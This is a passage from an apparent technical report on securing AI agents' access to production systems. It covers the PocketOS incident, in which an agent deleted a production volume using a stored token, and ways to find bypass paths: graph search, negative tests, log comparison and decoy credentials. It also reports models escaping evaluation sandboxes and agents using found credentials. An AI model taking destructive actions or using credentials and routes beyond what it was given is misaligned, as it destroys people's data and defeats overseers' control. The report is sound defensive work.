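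Alvim blames Crane for shifting responsibility for the company's own decisions onto software. On Railway's forum, sungkhum asked in *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* whether Railway would fix the weaknesses that had made the loss worse. Another participant replied that customers should be fine if they don't leave a production key in a random file. Crane answers that PocketOS would never have stored the token had it known what the token could do. That is a reasonable complaint about Railway's interface, but even a token limited to domains could have taken PocketOS's site offline, so the token did not belong in an ordinary file. The warnings about permanent deletion and backups were also in Railway's documentation, and PocketOS's most recent usable copy was three months old.

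ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took for an AI agent* quotes Darren Guccione of Keeper Security, which sells tools for managing access, calling the incident an access-control failure. That explanation fits the evidence better than one based on the model alone. PocketOS could have avoided this deletion by storing the token elsewhere, but only Railway could add a delay for every customer, and it knew the API had none.

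### What each remedy would have done

| Remedy | Likely result | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | Prevented the deletion, because Railway would have refused the call | The scope has to exclude production volumes |
| No token on disk | Prevented the call | The agent must not find another working login |
| Egress control | Prevented the call if it blocked Railway's API | The staging task must not need the same API |
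| Delayed deletion | Limited the damage, but did not prevent the call | Somebody has to notice and restore the volume in time |
| Separate backups | Only aided recovery | The copies have to be recent and usable |

Egress control is the least certain of these. The staging environment was also on Railway, so the agent may have needed Railway's API for legitimate work. A rule that allows or blocks a whole address can't distinguish a staging volume from a production one. PocketOS would have needed a gateway that read each request, or a broker that held the token and refused deletions.

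A narrower scope helps only if it leaves out the harmful operation. When Kaya and colleagues gave agents the restricted permissions that database vendors recommend, the agents could no longer drop tables on most systems but could still delete rows on nearly all of them. On four of the eight systems, including PostgreSQL and MySQL, the loss of original rows hardly changed.

Even with a 48-hour delay before permanent deletion, the agent would still have taken PocketOS offline. *Attach and detach on a soft-deleted volume didn't work as expected* (Anonymous, 2026) describes a customer who tried to reattach a deleted volume during the 48 hours and could not read it. According to Railway's automated reply, such a volume is frozen until an administrator uses the emailed link. Crane noticed the loss within minutes and could have restored the volume that afternoon. If a volume were deleted on a Friday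 afternoon, a company that noticed only on Monday morning would be too late, because the 48 hours would have ended on Sunday afternoon.

Kaya and colleagues' results support safeguards that nobody has to set up in advance. The database Cassandra takes a snapshot by default before it drops or empties a table, and their agents caused no permanent loss in 432 trials on it. On MySQL and SQLite, they caused permanent loss in 15% of trials. The comparison is somewhat unfair to MySQL, because the test set-up removed logs that might have helped to rebuild the data. In more than half of the trials with a loss, the agents had destroyed only a backup copy stored beside the original, which shows how exposed such copies are.

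If PocketOS had kept a separate daily backup, it would have been missing at most about a day of bookings while it waited for Railway, instead of three months' worth. Railway's *Back Up and Restore Postgres* recommends practising a restore and recording how long it took and how old the backup was.

Crane's first demand was a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as approval by text message. This would have prevented the deletion if the person had read the request and refused it. Requiring an extra field in the agent's request would give much less protection. Railway's local MCP server, for example, returns a preview of a destructive action and then requires the caller to send `confirm: true`, which an agent can do without asking anyone.

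### What Railway changed

Railway's *Changelog #0288*, published on May 1, announced that volumes deleted through the API would also remain recoverable for 48 hours. Abdelwahab adds that Railway delayed the deletion of backups as well. The delay is the strongest part of the response because it now applies whether the request comes from the dashboard, a script or an agent with a stolen token.

The delay covers deleting a volume but not wiping it, which erases its contents and keeps the volume. A reply in *Production Data Loss* (muckenhammer-create, 2026) made this distinction in May after another customer lost a database. Railway's *Backups* still warned in December that wiping a volume deletes all its backups. A customer had raised this problem the year before the PocketOS incident, in tlonny's *Is there a way to protect PG backups (from volume wipe)*, and learned that there seemed to be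 no way to prevent it. According to Railway's guide, only offsite copies survive the deletion of a volume or project.

The credential problem also remains, because as of December 2026 an account token can still do anything its owner can. In August, dimau asked in *Recommended way to work with Railway through AI Agents* for a read-only token to protect production from an agent. The accepted answer was that Railway had none, and it recommended instructing the agent to ask before doing anything destructive. PocketOS had relied on a similar safeguard. Applications that connect through OAuth, however, can request narrower, viewer-level access.

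Abdelwahab presents the MCP server as the safer route for agents because it offers only a fixed list of tools and uses short-lived tokens. With OAuth, the user also chooses which projects an agent can reach. But Abdelwahab's claim that an agent therefore can't go rogue is too strong. The tools Railway lists include some that can delete a backup or restore a database to an earlier time. Railway relies on the agent's own program to ask the user before destructive actions, and it advises keeping the server away from critical environments where possible.

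An agent with a shell doesn't have to use the MCP server. The default connection reuses the login that Railway's command-line program keeps on the user's machine, and since at least July that program has had a command that can run any API operation the login permits. An agent running under the account of someone who has logged in therefore still has access after a forgotten token is removed from a file.

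## Finding bypass paths by analysis, testing and log comparison

Crane learned what PocketOS's token could do only after an agent had used it. A company can look for bypass paths before an incident, starting with a list of everything an agent could use to change a resource.

### Listing the routes and searching them

The list has to cover connections, credentials and diagnostic interfaces, and no single record contains all three. Network rules show which machines can connect to the customer database. The database's settings show which accounts can delete from it. A scan of the agent's machine shows which credentials and local interfaces the agent can reach. Engineers' repair instructions are worth reading too, since they often describe a way around the gateway. In the running example, the list might look like this:

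| Route to the database | Credential | Can it delete? | Check on the route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gateway | Held by the gateway | Yes | Test accounts only |
| Agent's shell | Password in a deployment script | Yes | None |
| Monthly report tool | Reporting account | No | None |
| Old API endpoint | Token in a settings file | Yes | None |
| Debug console | None needed | Yes | None |

With five routes, anyone can see which ones remain after crossing out the gateway. A larger system needs a program, which also has to allow for credentials that the agent picks up along the way:

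1. Remove the gateway from the graph.
2. List the agent's tools and the credentials it starts with.
3. Add every component that the agent can reach with the credentials on the list.
4. Add every credential that those components expose.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the list stops growing. If it now includes deletion in the database, there is a bypass path.

Here the search finds the shell, the old endpoint and the console. The report tool can't delete anything, but it is still a risk if a table it reads contains another password. If the program records how it reached each component, it can also print the path so an engineer can close it.

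*Agentproof* (Xavier, Jolly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that searches agent workflows for paths that bypass controls. The program extracts the graph of steps from workflows built in four frameworks (LangGraph, CrewAI, AutoGen and Google's ADK). One check removes every human approval step from the graph and tests whether the agent can still reach a sensitive tool. Checking the structure of a graph with 5,000 steps took about 105 milliseconds.

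The evidence that it finds real problems is weaker. The team wrote all 18 test workflows, and the 10 it reports as lacking human approval failed a simpler check for whether a workflow contains any human step. In LangGraph, the program recognises a human step by the word "human" in its name. The graph also contains only the steps the framework declares, so it would not show a shell's connection to the database.

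### Why inventories go stale

Padilla (2026), in *Exposed by Design*, searched for MCP servers on the public internet in July 2026. Of the 464 servers confirmed in one scan, 41.6% had disappeared by the next, about 72 hours later. Padilla had to combine eleven sources because none listed all the servers.

Some of those servers may only have been offline, and a company's internal systems probably change more slowly than public hobby projects. But a company's list can become wrong without anyone deciding to add a route, for example when a developer installs an MCP server, a command-line program saves a login, or an engineer opens a firewall for an afternoon. A supplier can also add a route, as Railway did when it added a command for running any API operation to its command-line program.

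It is better to rebuild the list of routes every night from live network rules, active credentials and running programs than to ask teams to keep a document up to date, because a missing entry hides a route. An entry for a server that no longer exists only wastes a little time. With a nightly rebuild, a reviewer has to read only what changed since the day before.

### The Linux hook study

The same kind of search works on a program's code. In the early 2000s, developers were adding a framework called Linux Security Modules to the kernel, the core of the operating system. The framework consists of hooks, which are calls that check the installed security policy just before a sensitive operation. The developers placed the hooks by hand, so they could easily miss a path to one of these operations.

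Zhang, Edwards and Jaeger (2002), in *Using CQUAL for Static Analysis of Authorization Hook Placement*, looked for missed paths with static analysis, which examines code without running it:

1. Their scripts labelled files, sockets and other protected objects "unchecked" where a function first obtained them.
2. When an object passed a hook, its label changed to "checked".
3. Functions that performed sensitive operations accepted only "checked" objects. CQUAL, a program that tracks such labels, reported an error wherever an unchecked object could reach one of these functions.

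The team analysed four parts of Linux 2.4.9 and got 524 reports. Many came from functions that only set up an object or counted how many programs were using it, which needs no permission. The team identified these "safe" functions by hand and ran the analysis again.

| Part of the kernel | Reports at first | Reports without "safe" functions |
|---|---|---|
| File system | 73 | 37 |
| Memory management | 18 | 14 |
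| Networking | 431 | 73 |
| Communication between programs | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 524 | 126 |

The team demonstrated one exploitable flaw, in file locking. The kernel checked permission for a file, then looked the file up again before locking it, and the second lookup could return a different file. The team posted a patch, and later kernels included the fix. Silverlock's rule, to freeze a request before deciding whether to allow it, guards against the same mistake in a gateway.

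Other reports were harder to classify. A program that had mapped a file into its memory could keep reading the file after its permissions changed. The framework's developers regarded a check on every read as optional and documented the inconsistency. The kernel also skipped some checks on operations it started itself, such as writing a copy of a crashed program's memory to disk.

The 524 reports yielded one demonstrated flaw, which is a poor return for the people who have to read them. The computer needed only about half an hour to prepare the code and 10 minutes to analyse it. False alarms also make reviewers careless. Anthropic found that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, which left those environments in use for longer.

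The analysis could also miss flaws. It ignored global variables, which made up less than 2% of the protected objects, and it could wrongly treat an object as checked when the code had taken it from inside another object. Finding no flaws would therefore not have proved that the hooks mediated every access.

Running the program has the opposite weakness, because it reveals only the paths that a test uses. *Runtime Verification of Authorization Hook Placement for the Linux Security Modules Framework* (Edwards, Jaeger and Zhang, 2002) describes tools that the same team had built for this kind of testing. Ordinary test programs would probably not have exposed the locking flaw, because they don't switch files between the check and the lock.

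### Similar studies of agent software

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have traced every path through an agent framework's code, from the model's tool call to its effect, as Zhang and colleagues did for parts of Linux. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (2026) lists several static analysers for agents. They examine things like workflow graphs, stored credentials, sandbox use and the flow of private data between tools.

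The closest equivalent, *Give Them an Inch and They Will Take a Mile* (Huang, Dai and colleagues, 2026), covers MCP servers. It presents a program that finds where a server receives a tool call, follows the code to sensitive operations such as running a command, and looks for an authorisation check along the way. If the code contains a check but its effect is unclear, the program runs the tool to see whether the server rejects the call. In a sample of 100 projects, the program found 92.3% of the authorisation checks in Python code and 90.1% in JavaScript and TypeScript, with false-positive rates below 5%.

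Of 6,137 servers, it classed 2,846 (46.4%) as insecure. Some had no check, while others approved one caller and then accepted calls from anyone. An outsider could probably exploit fewer servers than this, because the sample includes servers that run only on a user's own machine. The team separately examined 87 popular MCP projects and found 8 with flaws that could let an attacker run commands remotely.

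In *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, Mellafe Zuvic (2026) audited the source code of three agent frameworks, counting LangChain and LangGraph as one, alongside LlamaIndex and the payment company Stripe's agent toolkit. All three limit which tools an agent has, but none of them, by default, checks the values in each call against a policy and refuses the call if the check fails. A developer who gives an agent a refund tool must therefore add a rule about who may receive the money.

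Static analysis also depends on whether the analyser can parse the code. *Auditing MCP Servers for Over-Privileged Tool Capabilities* (2026) describes a test on nine deliberately vulnerable servers. Static analysis flagged both Python servers but none of the seven JavaScript servers, because the analyser could not parse JavaScript properly. Running the servers in a sandbox identified all seven.

### Negative tests

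Unlike most software tests, a negative test passes only if a forbidden action fails. In the running example, the test creates a dummy record marked as a real customer, tries to delete it, and then checks whether it is still in the database. An error message isn't enough, because a program can report an error after deleting the record.

Each negative test needs a matching test that tries a permitted action from the same place. If the database is down, every forbidden deletion fails, so every negative test passes. The matching test, which deletes a dummy account through the gateway, would also fail, showing that those passes are not evidence that the controls work.

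The tests also need to run from the agent's own account, machine and network, because an engineer's laptop may have different routes. Each protection needs a separate test too, since a firewall can hide the fact that the database accepts an old password.

| Where the test starts | Forbidden action | Protection tested |
|---|---|---|
| Gateway's deletion tool | Delete a dummy customer | Gateway's policy |
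| Agent's shell | Connect to the database | Egress control |
| Test machine allowed through the firewall | Log in with each credential found on the agent's machine | Removal of old credentials |
| Database session under the agent's account | Delete a dummy customer | Rule inside the database |
| Subagent | Delete a dummy customer with any of its tools | Limits on subagents |

The subagent needs a separate test because it may call a tool through a path that bypasses a guard placed beside the main model, as *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) points out.

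Mellafe Zuvic wrote 48 negative tests, each a call that should be refused, for ScopeGate, a program that checks an agent's tool calls before they run. The tests exposed a bug in an early version, which refused any payment above a limit. It let through "not a number", a special value computers use for the result of an impossible calculation, because that value is not greater than any limit. The corrected version accepts an amount only if it is a finite number between zero and the limit, and it refused all 48 calls.

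Mellafe Zuvic also had a language model try to get past ScopeGate for 40 rounds, giving it the reason for each refusal. None of its 29 unauthorised attempts succeeded. Even if those attempts were independent, a true success rate of almost 10% would produce 29 straight failures about one time in twenty. When the rules are fixed, testers learn more from trying a new kind of request than from repeating an old one.

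The full set of tests should run after every change to tools, permissions or network rules, before the change reaches production. A new tool may contain its own connection to the database, and a wider permission may cover more than the engineer intended. Kodathala's scan of configuration files can run at the same stage. Running the tests nightly as well would catch changes made by suppliers or by engineers outside the normal process.

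### Testing a failed enforcement point

A gateway that refuses every forbidden call when working normally may still let some through when it fails. The team can test this in a copy of the system by stopping the gateway, slowing it beyond its time limit, cutting its connection to the policy store and filling the disk that holds its log. During each fault, the team sends both permitted and forbidden deletion requests. If the policy is to fail closed, no account should be deleted and someone should receive an alert.

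*Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes llmmas-otel, a tool that records each step an agent takes and can inject failures into tool calls, model calls and messages between agents.

Leaving the agent running during the fault is useful because an agent is likely to look for another route when it is refused, as in Kaya and colleagues' trials. The test should continue until the gateway has recovered. Queued calls then need a new decision, since an administrator may have revoked a permission during the outage.

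### Comparing two logs

Comparing logs can reveal a bypass path that tests missed because nobody thought of it, although only after an agent has used it.

Suppose that in one day the gateway records 10,000 authorised calls to the customer database, and the database records 10,012. The totals alone don't show how many calls bypassed the gateway. It could be 12 if every authorised call arrived, or 30 if 18 of them didn't.

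Request identifiers can help find database calls that bypassed the gateway. The gateway gives each call a random identifier, writes it in its log and sends it with the request. The database writes the same identifier in its log. A program then pairs each gateway entry with one database entry that has the same identifier, operation and account number. For example, if the gateway log has 10,000 entries and the database log has 10,012, every gateway entry may have a match, leaving 12 unmatched database entries.

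| Left over | What the entries show | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | An identifier that already has a partner | The gateway resent a request after losing the connection |
| 2 | An identifier from the previous day's gateway log | The calls ran just after midnight |
| 3 | No identifier, and the account of a nightly clean-up program | Scheduled maintenance that policy exempts |
| 1 | No identifier, and an engineer's name | Approved emergency access |
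| 2 | No identifier, and the agent's machine | None |

The last two need an investigation. The other ten can be treated as harmless only if other evidence supports that explanation. The gateway's error log should show four lost connections, and the emergency access should have an approval. A repeated identifier could also mean that an agent copied one from an approved call and attached it to a direct request. Hiding identifiers from the agent makes this harder. If the gateway also signs the identifier together with the full request, the database can reject an identifier copied onto a different request.

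The program must also allow for differences in how the logs record the same action. If deleting an account also deletes its invoices, the database may write several entries for one request. If the logs' clocks differ by a few seconds, a call near midnight can be recorded on different days, so it helps to include a few minutes on either side of the period.

The two unexplained calls never reached the gateway, so its log alone could not have revealed them. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes AEGIS, a system that signs its records and links them in a chain so that anyone can detect a later alteration. Such a log is good evidence of what the gateway decided, but it would still contain only 10,000 entries, without the two calls. The second log has to come from the resource, and the agent must not be able to edit it.

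When an outside service doesn't record a customer's identifiers, the company can give the gateway a credential that nothing else uses and investigate any change made under a different one. It can also match calls by time, operation and account, although two similar calls in the same second may be impossible to tell apart. If the service records changes but not reads, the comparison will miss an agent that copies data.

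How soon the logs are compared also matters. A nightly comparison would have revealed the PocketOS deletion hours after the customer found it. For deletions and payments, the database can send an alert as soon as a request arrives without a valid identifier or, better, refuse the request.

### Decoy credentials

A decoy credential looks real but gives access to nothing, and no legitimate program uses it. The company leaves one where an agent might find it, such as an old script, a settings file or a database table. Any attempt to log in with it raises an alarm. If each place has a different decoy, the alarm also shows where the agent found it.

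An alarm from a decoy credential is easier to interpret than most, because the decoy has no normal use. False alarms come mainly from security scanners and engineers who try a password they have found, so the security team needs a private list of the decoys. An alarm shows that the agent will try a credential nobody gave it, though not that it meant harm. That is reason enough to pause the session and look for real credentials nearby.

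The absence of an alarm is weaker evidence. The models that found Kaya and colleagues' planted credential used it 23% of the time. If another agent behaved the same way and each discovery were independent, one discovery would probably not trigger an alarm, but ten would trigger at least one about 93% of the time. A stronger model may behave differently or recognise the decoy.

An attempt to use a decoy also has to reach the service that monitors it. If egress control blocks the connection, that service can't raise an alarm, so either the egress proxy needs to report the blocked connection or the decoy needs to belong to a service the agent is allowed to contact.

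### Anthropic's reviews of evaluation transcripts

An open route can go unnoticed for a long time when nobody tests for it. In Anthropic's 2026 cybersecurity evaluations, the company and an outside partner each believed that the test machines had no internet access. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how the company discovered the mistake.

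Anthropic began its review on July 23, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment. Anthropic stopped all cybersecurity evaluations that day and had identified three incidents by the next. The review covered 141,006 runs, six of which were involved in the incidents. The earliest incidents dated from April and had gone unnoticed for about three months. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had reached by July 30 had not noticed anything either.

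A fourth incident, in January, took longer to find, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic did not discover it until August. SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident* describes a batch of transcripts that the first review missed. The batch was not in the inventory of records to search, so the review could not find anything in it.

In the wider search, Anthropic first scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and flagged 9.2 million, or about 2%. Claude then reviewed the flagged transcripts and found no other incident as serious.

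Before the summer, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling is a poor way to find something this rare. A random 1% of the 141,006 runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a random 10% a 47% chance. A negative test takes much less work. Before each run, a script on the test machine tries to reach an outside address, and the run starts only if the attempt fails. Anthropic lists validating every internet path beforehand as one measure that could have exposed the problem sooner.

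In August, Anthropic acknowledged that it had been relying largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. It added a classifier that watches for attempts to escape and for unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, it stops the tool call from running, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic also moved its high-risk internal cybersecurity tests to stronger isolation. The classifier adds to the sealed network but can't replace it. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on robots that keep learning, found that training a model to refuse produced general caution instead of obedience to the specific rule. It also found that a behavioural test could not distinguish two different models. For these reasons, the paper places enforcement outside the model.

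When outside partners test Anthropic's unreleased models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, Anthropic now asks them to block internet access by default, keep API keys outside the test environment and verify the configuration before every evaluation. It also asks them to have the model look for weaknesses in the sandbox and then try to escape, under close human supervision and without internet access. The model must stop and report if it succeeds. Because an evaluation may involve thousands of runs, Anthropic recommends testing the sandbox this way at length before the first run.
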